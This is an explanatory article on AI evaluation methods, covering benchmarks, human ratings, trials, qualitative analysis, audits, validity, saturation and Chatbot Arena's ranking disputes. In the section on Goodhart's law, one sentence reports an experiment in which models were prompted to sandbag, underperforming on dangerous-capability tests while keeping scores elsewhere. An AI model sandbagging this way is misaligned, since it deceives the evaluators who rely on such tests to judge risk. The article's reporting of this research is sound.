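# Human Evaluation, Qualitative Analysis and Audits as Complements to AI Benchmarks

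## Benchmarks, human evaluation, qualitative analysis and audits

AI evaluation is the study of how well an artificial intelligence system works and what happens when people use it. Its most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone with access to a model can rerun them, but they are much less useful for predicting how patients in a hospital or pupils in a school will use a system. Evaluators therefore also collect people's ratings of a system's answers, run experiments with users, read records of conversations, observe the system in use and audit the organisations behind it. Most of these methods come from older fields such as psychology, medicine and accounting, as does much of their vocabulary.

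### What a benchmark is and where the practice came from

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts together as a shared way to compare methods. A metric is a rule that summarises a system's performance as a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. The quality of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

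Computer buyers used benchmarks before AI researchers did, running the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. In AI, the practice grew out of a loss of trust. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation in the 1960s and concluded that the field had fallen for attractive theories instead of producing working translations. Funding nearly stopped until the mid-1980s, when Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research funding agency, built a programme around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM promoted the common task framework, in which competitors try to learn the same prediction from a public training dataset and a referee scores their entries on data they have not seen.

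*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes an early test of speech recognition in which two teams ran their systems on 100 recorded sentences. Speakers also visited each laboratory and read sentences aloud, to imitate a live demonstration. When the speaker waited for the machine after each sentence, the systems got through only three to five of the thirty sentences in half an hour. Benchmarks since then have mostly followed the recorded part of the test.

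The framework spread because it suited both sponsors and researchers. In a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that it began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud" and turned out to speed up communication and lower the barriers to entry. Raji and colleagues note that researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Outside speech and language, the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, traces the field's habit of treating datasets as benchmarks to that period.

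### One chatbot, six methods

Suppose that a company offers a chatbot that answers health questions, and a health service has to decide whether to recommend it to patients.

The quickest evidence would come from a benchmark, most obviously OpenAI's HealthBench. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports. A language model generated most of the conversations. Physicians then wrote the criteria for a good reply to each one, 48,562 in total according to *Medmarks* (2026), and another model checks the chatbot's replies against them. OpenAI found that this model agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The choice of metric still matters, because an average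 hides the worst case, in which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third. Whichever score the health service uses, it measures written replies to written conversations, and no patient took part in the test.

Human raters could grade the chatbot's answers, or compare two answers and pick the better one. The result is often a label. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were labelled "highly problematic". Raters can notice a fault that nobody thought to write a criterion for. But they are still judging text, and a clinician at a desk may read it quite differently from a worried parent.

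An experiment can include people like that parent. Researchers randomly give some people the chatbot, leave the others to their usual sources, and compare what the two groups decide to do. One team has done this with health advice. Some of the people who receive the chatbot will ignore it, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates the effect of being assigned the AI from the effect on those who used it, and warns against claiming simply that "AI causes improvement". The health service would probably want to know the effect of being assigned the chatbot, since it can recommend one but cannot make anyone use it.

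If the experiment finds no benefit, the transcripts may show why even if the numbers don't. A transcript is the full record of an interaction, including any tools the system used. Analysts read a sample and label it with a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and examples. They might find that users leave out the symptom that matters and the chatbot never asks about it. A benchmark whose conversations already contain the symptom would miss this problem.

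Observation in a clinic covers what happens around the conversation, such as whether the nurse asks all the same questions again and whether patients tell the chatbot things they would not tell the doctor, or the reverse. A study of Google's chatbot partly reproduced such conditions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat, never had to stop one on the safety grounds fixed in advance, and corrected or added to up to six. Most evaluations cannot offer real patients, as this one did. But the study had no comparison group, ran at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company, so it leaves open whether patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary intake interview.

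In an audit, someone with a defined degree of independence from a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. The criteria might require that the chatbot send every user with signs of a stroke to emergency care, and that the company investigate complaints within a week. The auditor would test the chatbot for the first and check the company's records for the second. The health service would learn whether the company meets the criteria, but that finding is only as useful as the criteria.

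### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* explains that psychologists look for consistency over time, across the items of a test and between raters. A health benchmark would be unreliable if the same chatbot scored 60 on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, or if two physicians often gave opposite judgments of the same reply.

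A consistent measure can still be worthless. The chapter's example is a person who believes that index finger length reflects self-esteem and so measures it with a ruler. The readings would be nearly identical a week later, but they would have nothing to do with self-esteem. The equivalent for the chatbot would be scoring its replies by word count.

A consistent bias can be hard to spot in practice. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI model graded treatment plans by experts and by AI for nineteen written rheumatology cases. It scored each plan on following policy and on fit with the evidence, using the same body of guidelines for both. Two runs agreed well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 on the two scores (1 would be perfect). The model rated the experts' plans above the AI's for following policy, but level with or below them for fit with the evidence. The experts' plans may have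 had a weakness, or the grader may be biased. More runs cannot settle this, because a consistent bias would appear in every run. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Settling the question takes outside evidence, such as the judgment of an independent panel of experts or data on what later happened to patients.

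Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The "construct" is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or safety. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several kinds of evidence for construct validity. For the chatbot, this evidence would show that the test questions cover the whole of safe health advice, including emergencies and drug interactions, and that chatbots with higher scores lead to fewer bad outcomes. It would also show that the scores rise and fall with those on other tests of safe advice, and not with something irrelevant like fluent English.

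Philosophers disagree about whether validity belongs to the test or to the conclusion that somebody draws from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible but work with the latter, and it is the more practical one for a reader of scores. They start with what a score supports on its own. For a model f and a test set of n examples, the score is an average error:

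R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's output falls from that answer. The goal is to estimate the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average of ℓ over every case that the same source could produce. The score is a sound estimate if the test data are independent of the model and consist of enough independent draws from one population. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

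Any larger conclusion needs more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support the inference I. Concluding from a HealthBench score that "patients will be safe with this chatbot" requires assuming at least that the generated conversations resemble real ones, that the physicians' criteria track harm, and that patients act on what they read. Any of these assumptions could be false without changing the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka advise writing down the assumptions, looking for evidence on each, and narrowing the conclusion to what that evidence supports.

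External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. It is as much a concern for experiments and field studies as for benchmarks. For example, 98 patients at one hospital may not resemble patients elsewhere, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes external validity from construct validity and from internal validity, which is whether access to the AI caused the difference. A trial can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Usage varies, and Raji and colleagues treat construct validity as a kind of external validity.

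### First-order and second-order effects

The accuracy of the chatbot's reply is a first-order effect. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, use that term for a system's immediate output and its properties, such as whether it is correct or toxic. A second-order effect is a consequence of using the system, such as a patient staying at home instead of going to hospital, or a doctor's appointments running longer because patients arrive with printouts. Schwartz and colleagues stress long-term outcomes, but a decision that changes within the hour is also a second-order effect. They use "third-order" for broader changes that come from AI's role in society, such as a shift in which medical jobs exist.

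An accurate reply can still harm a frightened reader who fixes on the wrong sentence, and a mediocre one can help if it gets someone to a doctor in time. In Schwartz and colleagues' scheme, benchmarking covers only first-order questions. Testing with users or in the place of use can capture second-order effects, as can program evaluation, which studies whether a service or policy achieves its purpose.

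Researchers have focused mostly on the first level. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and 15% combined them. The share that studied second-order effects may well be lower than 30%, because human-centred evaluation can include rating the tone of an answer, which is still a rating of the output.

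### Judging, training and supervising

People do at least three different jobs around an AI system, and the same phrases are often used for all of them. For example, a physician might read a chatbot's reply and mark it as unsafe. If the mark goes into a table of results, the physician is evaluating the system. If the developer uses the mark to adjust the model to produce fewer such replies, the physician is supplying training feedback. If the mark stops the reply before a patient sees it, the physician is overseeing the system in operation.

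The phrase "human in the loop" causes much of the confusion because it has more than one meaning. Church and Hestness use it for a form of evaluation in which judges score a system's outputs after it has run. In discussions of safety, it more often means a person who can step in while the system is working. For comparing methods, human-in-the-loop evaluation means evaluation in which people use the system under test or judge its outputs. This does not protect anyone who uses the system afterwards.

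Mixing the jobs also affects what a result means. If a developer trains a model on the raters' verdicts and then reports the same verdicts as a test, the test data are no longer independent of the model, as they should be. In the study of Google's chatbot, the physicians were both a safeguard and a source of data. Because they corrected or added to some of the chats, patients were using a chatbot supervised by a doctor, and the result is not a safety record for the chatbot alone.

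### What "qualitative" and "audit" describe

Qualitative analysis is the systematic interpretation of text, behaviour or interviews to find out what happened and why, rather than how often. It is defined by a kind of data and a way of working with it, while an audit is defined by a set of criteria and the examiner's independence from the examined. Either can occur without the other, although writing about AI often groups them together as if both terms meant anything that isn't a benchmark.

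An audit can be wholly quantitative. For example, an outside body might send the chatbot a thousand scripted emergencies, count how many times it fails to recommend an ambulance, and compare the count with a limit fixed beforehand. When the company's own designers read two hundred transcripts to learn why users give up halfway, they are doing qualitative analysis but not an audit. Some audits also use qualitative evidence. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022) cites a guide to internal audits, also by Raji but with other colleagues, that recommends interviewing managers and engineers to capture "what falls outside the measurements and metrics". Internal auditors work for the company they examine, which is why the definition refers to a degree of independence.

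Qualitative research can reveal things that a quantitative measure misses, so it is more than a preliminary step towards one. Bartolo and Thomas imagine a study of whether AI makes doctors less attentive. Researchers could track eye contact across many appointments and find no difference on average. They could also interview the people in the room and learn that some patients felt ignored while others noticed no change or even felt better attended to. Both findings could be correct, because the average can stay the same while some patients get less eye contact, and because a patient can feel ignored even if the doctor's eye contact hasn't changed.

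## Why a benchmark score may not answer the question

A benchmark score measures only how many items a system got right under a particular scoring rule and set-up. People who use scores usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model can reason or is safe to release. The difference matters more as scores gain official uses. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk.

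Critics argue that optimising a metric weakens its link to the goal, that a finite test cannot represent a general ability, and that a score leaves out the user and the setting. These arguments don't all support the same remedy.

### When the metric becomes the target

A metric is nearly always a proxy for something else. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in medical records best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, although none makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed a stroke only when a patient had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and left with the billing code for one, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

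Nobody was gaming the metric in that case, but the problem gets worse when people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in 1975, after central banks had set targets for monetary measures that had tracked inflation. In most cases, the measures then stopped tracking it. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the 2000s, for example, the government set targets for waiting times in English emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to the official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been.

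Software can have the same weakness. At least 22 US states used programs that graded essays mainly on features like sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and these programs gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. Thomas and Uminsky think AI is especially exposed to Goodhart's law because training a model means adjusting it to reduce a numerical measure of error, so the measure is the target from the start.

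A benchmark is supposed to stay out of a model's training data, but it often doesn't. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for coding competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 and none of those posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. Developers may inflate scores without intending to. Bean and colleagues note that a field that keeps trying to raise one score will keep the techniques that happen to suit that test. Scores can also be too low. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless tests, a tactic called sandbagging.

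David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose work Thomas and Uminsky summarise, separate four ways in which a proxy can fail:

- **Regressional:** the proxy differs from the goal, and selecting for high scores also selects for the difference.
- **Extremal:** the two go together in the ordinary range but come apart at the extremes.
- **Causal:** they are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
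- **Adversarial:** somebody games the proxy.

A secret test set helps mainly with the last of these. It would not have helped with the stroke model.

Thomas and Uminsky would keep metrics, but they recommend using several at once, since it is harder to game them all, and not merging them into a single score. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria instead. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend adding qualitative accounts, because nobody can predict everything users will experience, and involving the people a system affects most. However, *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that publishing every available measure of a quality such as fairness does not remove the need to justify which ones should count.

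### A finite test and a general ability

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can cover everything "general" ability would include, just as no museum can contain everything in the world. Their title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly does. After touring rooms such as the Carrot Room, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

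One example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that its creators presented as the most comprehensive coverage of the image world. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose origin could be traced came from the United States and about 1% from China. Another is GLUE, a set of English-language tasks meant to measure general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. No theory of language implied that the chosen tasks together measured general language understanding. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called beating the human score on GLUE's successor a milestone toward general AI.

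Psychologists also infer general abilities from finite tests, so finiteness cannot be the whole problem with benchmarks. They look for scores that correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which each score reflects an unobserved ability that several tests share, plus error and effects specific to that test. Researchers can then test whether an ability is general by checking, for example, whether models' scores on several mathematics benchmarks correlate. If they do, those scores together are better evidence of mathematical ability than a score on any single benchmark.

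Safety benchmarks do worse on discriminant validity. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present a model as safer when it is only more capable.

A high score can also come from a shortcut. In another of their examples, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had actually learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed images with drains from the training data.

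Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest systematic test suites, audits and adversarial tests, as well as analysing errors, breaking results down by group and changing one feature of an input at a time. They also recommend removing parts of a system to see what each contributes (ablation) and measuring properties such as energy use. Researchers could do most of this without involving users.

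### How common the problems are

Bean and colleagues give the best estimate of how often benchmarks fall short. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and AI screening cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined, sampled, scored and justified what it measured.

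Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching provided at least part of the scoring in 81.3%, while 13.0% used human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

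Some of these numbers depend on judgment. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reviewers probably find it harder to agree on whether a definition is "contested" than on whether a paper reports a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

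Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed criticism of benchmarks. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations in both directions, and collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to commercial incentives. One study in the collection compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed and found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most urgently requested. Another examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results.

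Because this review was a search for criticism, it shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Both reviews find that definitions are weak and statistical testing is rare, but the reviews aren't fully independent, since both build on Raji and colleagues' account of what a benchmark is.

### The missing user and setting

Even a perfect test of a model can leave out what matters when people use the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point about professional exams, noting that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

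In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) use misinformation to show what checking a model's output leaves out. Evaluators can find a chatbot's false statements by reading its output, but they need studies with people to learn whether users believe them, and studies of the wider systems in which people use the chatbot to learn how the claims spread. Similarly, AI-written code may run correctly but be so hard to follow that users misapply it. A benchmark that only runs the code would miss this problem, but developers can add a test of legibility once monitoring reveals it.

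Weidinger and colleagues want what people learn from using AI systems to improve the early tests. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Medicines go through trials before approval, and people report side effects afterwards. Reports to a US database helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. Those figures are three years old and may well have risen. They think the usual alternatives to benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and one-off audits, also fall far short of systematic assessment.

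The setting matters even when no person is involved. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% when the software around it let it carry forward notes that it chose to keep, and 99.9% when that software also preserved its reasoning between steps. Each score measures the model and its set-up together, so the 99.9% score would mislead a buyer whose own set-up is more like the one that produced 62.7%.

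### What saturation does and does not imply

People often cite saturation as proof that benchmarks are failing. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but low, the paper calls it stagnation.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

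S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, an estimate of how far chance alone could separate two scores. A value of S near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

That total depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth best scores 90%, treating the test as having 100 questions gives an index of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions gives an index of practically zero. Across the 60 benchmarks, switching to the full count barely changed the ranking from most to least saturated, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed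 in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

The evidence on what causes saturation is also limited in places. Akhtar and colleagues report that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They also link saturation to benchmark age, with rates of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

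FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the rise. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but memorisation would have pushed it the other way. Scoring faults do not explain the rise either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults affecting two problems, including one fault in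 the automatic grader, and two problems out of 48 could account for only a few percentage points.

The models did become much better at such problems. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, if a saturated test was valid, the task it measured can count as solved. But Tier 4 can no longer show how much better the next model is. It might still separate weaker models, since only one model is near the ceiling, rather than five with indistinguishable scores.

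Tier 4 also never measured whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem or help a mathematician understand a proof. Evidence on these abilities has to come from elsewhere, and some of it has been favourable. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

### The case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticism but still defends benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine learning researchers put test sets online for anyone to use as often as they liked, although statisticians advised locking them away. According to the textbooks, this should have ruined the results, yet the field advanced.

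Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than scores do. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the order was the same again. Accuracy scores did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

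For the health service choosing between chatbots, this would make a benchmark more useful for comparing two of them than for deciding whether either is good enough to recommend. But the evidence concerns image classifiers, and Hardt says that rankings of language models are less stable. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training data was closer to the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top. All this research compares one dataset with another, so it does not show that the model with the better score is also better for its users.

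Benchmarks also have a practical advantage, because a bad result is hard to explain away, even for people with a good theory and a polished demonstration. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI systems failed to beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

Benchmarks have become more expensive to run. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. A laptop could run the older GLUE tests within a few hours.

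### Building better benchmarks

Some researchers respond to the criticism by improving benchmarks. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that includes defining the quality being measured, testing for contamination and analysing errors. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates 158 benchmarks on whether they separate strong models from weak ones, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely developers use them. These ratings would help someone avoid a test that leaves little room for improvement, but a benchmark could do well on all three counts and still measure the wrong thing. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

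*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover AI's effects on people. It turns expert opinion and 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each describing a helpful or harmful behaviour. For example, it counts guiding a student towards an answer as helpful and doing the work without any explanation as harmful. Another AI model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model being tested, and an AI judge decides whether the behaviour occurred. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. In the cases that experts reviewed, the judge's verdict matched that of the expert majority 83.3% of the time.

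ImpactBench is closer to real use than a set of single questions. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which the performance of 15 language models fell by about 39% on average when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. But no people took part in ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations, so it did not measure changes in anyone's wellbeing. It measures first-order behaviour that research has linked to second-order effects, and the strength of that link will vary by metric. The scenarios were also designed to put pressure on the models, so the 53.1% is not a rate of harm in ordinary use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves say that such evaluation must ultimately relate behaviour to validated human outcomes.

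### Supplementing or replacing benchmarks

Goodhart's law applies to any measure that becomes a target. If developers competed on user ratings or audit results, they would learn to raise those too. The law is therefore a better argument for using several kinds of evidence, and keeping some of it out of training, than for replacing benchmarks.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Position* from the history of research. Around 2000, neural networks looked weaker than a rival method on the benchmarks of the time, and the field turned its attention elsewhere. Neural networks later became the foundation of modern AI. Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks, adding other forms of evaluation, and protecting work that cannot yet compete on scores.

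The argument that tests are finite is mostly an objection to the claims people make from scores. Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but object when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Dropping the test would not fix that overgeneralization. A trial with 500 patients is also finite, and researchers can overgeneralize from it in the same way.

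The absence of users is a more serious problem. A test without patients, however well designed, cannot show the health service what patients do after reading a chatbot's reply. A benchmark can still come before a trial with patients, because there is little point in running a trial of a chatbot that fails to recognise a stroke in a written description.

Replacing benchmarks altogether would be justified only if scores barely predicted results in use. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields. There is evidence that scores are poor predictors in medicine. In mathematics, users often want only a correct proof, so testing the output comes much closer to testing how well it serves them.

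## Human ratings and comparisons of AI outputs

Evaluators ask people to judge AI outputs that can't be checked against a stored answer, such as an explanation of a diagnosis or a letter to a landlord. The judges can be anyone who visits a website or specialists with decades of experience, and the meaning of their judgments depends a good deal on how the evaluator asks the question.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

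In the simpler design, a judge grades one output, for example with a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5 for accuracy. These grades can show whether an answer is acceptable, but each judge has to decide what a 4 means, and that standard varies between people and over time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. These judgments don't require a fixed standard and tend to be more stable, but the better output may still be bad.

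Chatbot Arena, a public voting website, collects both ratings and comparisons of AI answers. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The first three options compare the answers with each other. Visitors choose "both are bad" when neither answer meets their own standard. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

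Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used this difference to test whether people's standards change. They analysed 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within the same pair. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024 the stronger model in a pair still won the same share of the votes that had a winner.

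Voters seem to have become pickier as they got used to better AI. The same voters grew harsher over time, so a change in who voted cannot fully explain the rise, which also appeared on easy English prompts. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share, and had labels for the prompts but not their text. Still, a company that sees more thumbs-down on an unchanged chatbot should not assume that the chatbot has got worse. One way to correct for the drift is to have people judge some unchanged models in the same period and subtract the change in those ratings. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' pairs, the average monthly rise shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19.

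### How votes become a ranking

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Most leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength uᵢ. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out, the probability that a judge picks i over j is proportional to that strength:

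P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.56, or 64%, so A gets about 64 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. A 20-point lead gives A only a 53% chance. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of these predictions, so a score of 1,200 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

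Software fits the model by searching for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A and C are never compared. The fitted scores put A 100 points above B and 200 above C, which predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

That prediction could be wrong, because voters might like A for its code and C for its poems, and a single scale can't represent this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method requires a fair sample of comparisons, transitive preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), and a chain of comparisons connecting every model to every other. Chatbot Arena first used Elo's own method, which updates the scores after each contest, so the results depend on the order of the votes. It later switched to Bradley-Terry.

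### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

Singh and colleagues examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Their main complaint was that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will be lucky with their votes, so the best observed score will on average be too high.

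The main dispute is over how much too high the scores are. Singh and colleagues' simulations do not settle this, because they show a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena replied that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

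Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, but a developer with many entries can exploit such chance differences. If those margins are 95% intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. This is far less than 100 points, but enough to move a model past several others in a crowded part of the table.

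Two variants of a larger model that really did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, and Arena argues that it is good to help a developer find its better version. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive. If developers can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best, they benefit from gaming the site, and the public never sees the other scores.

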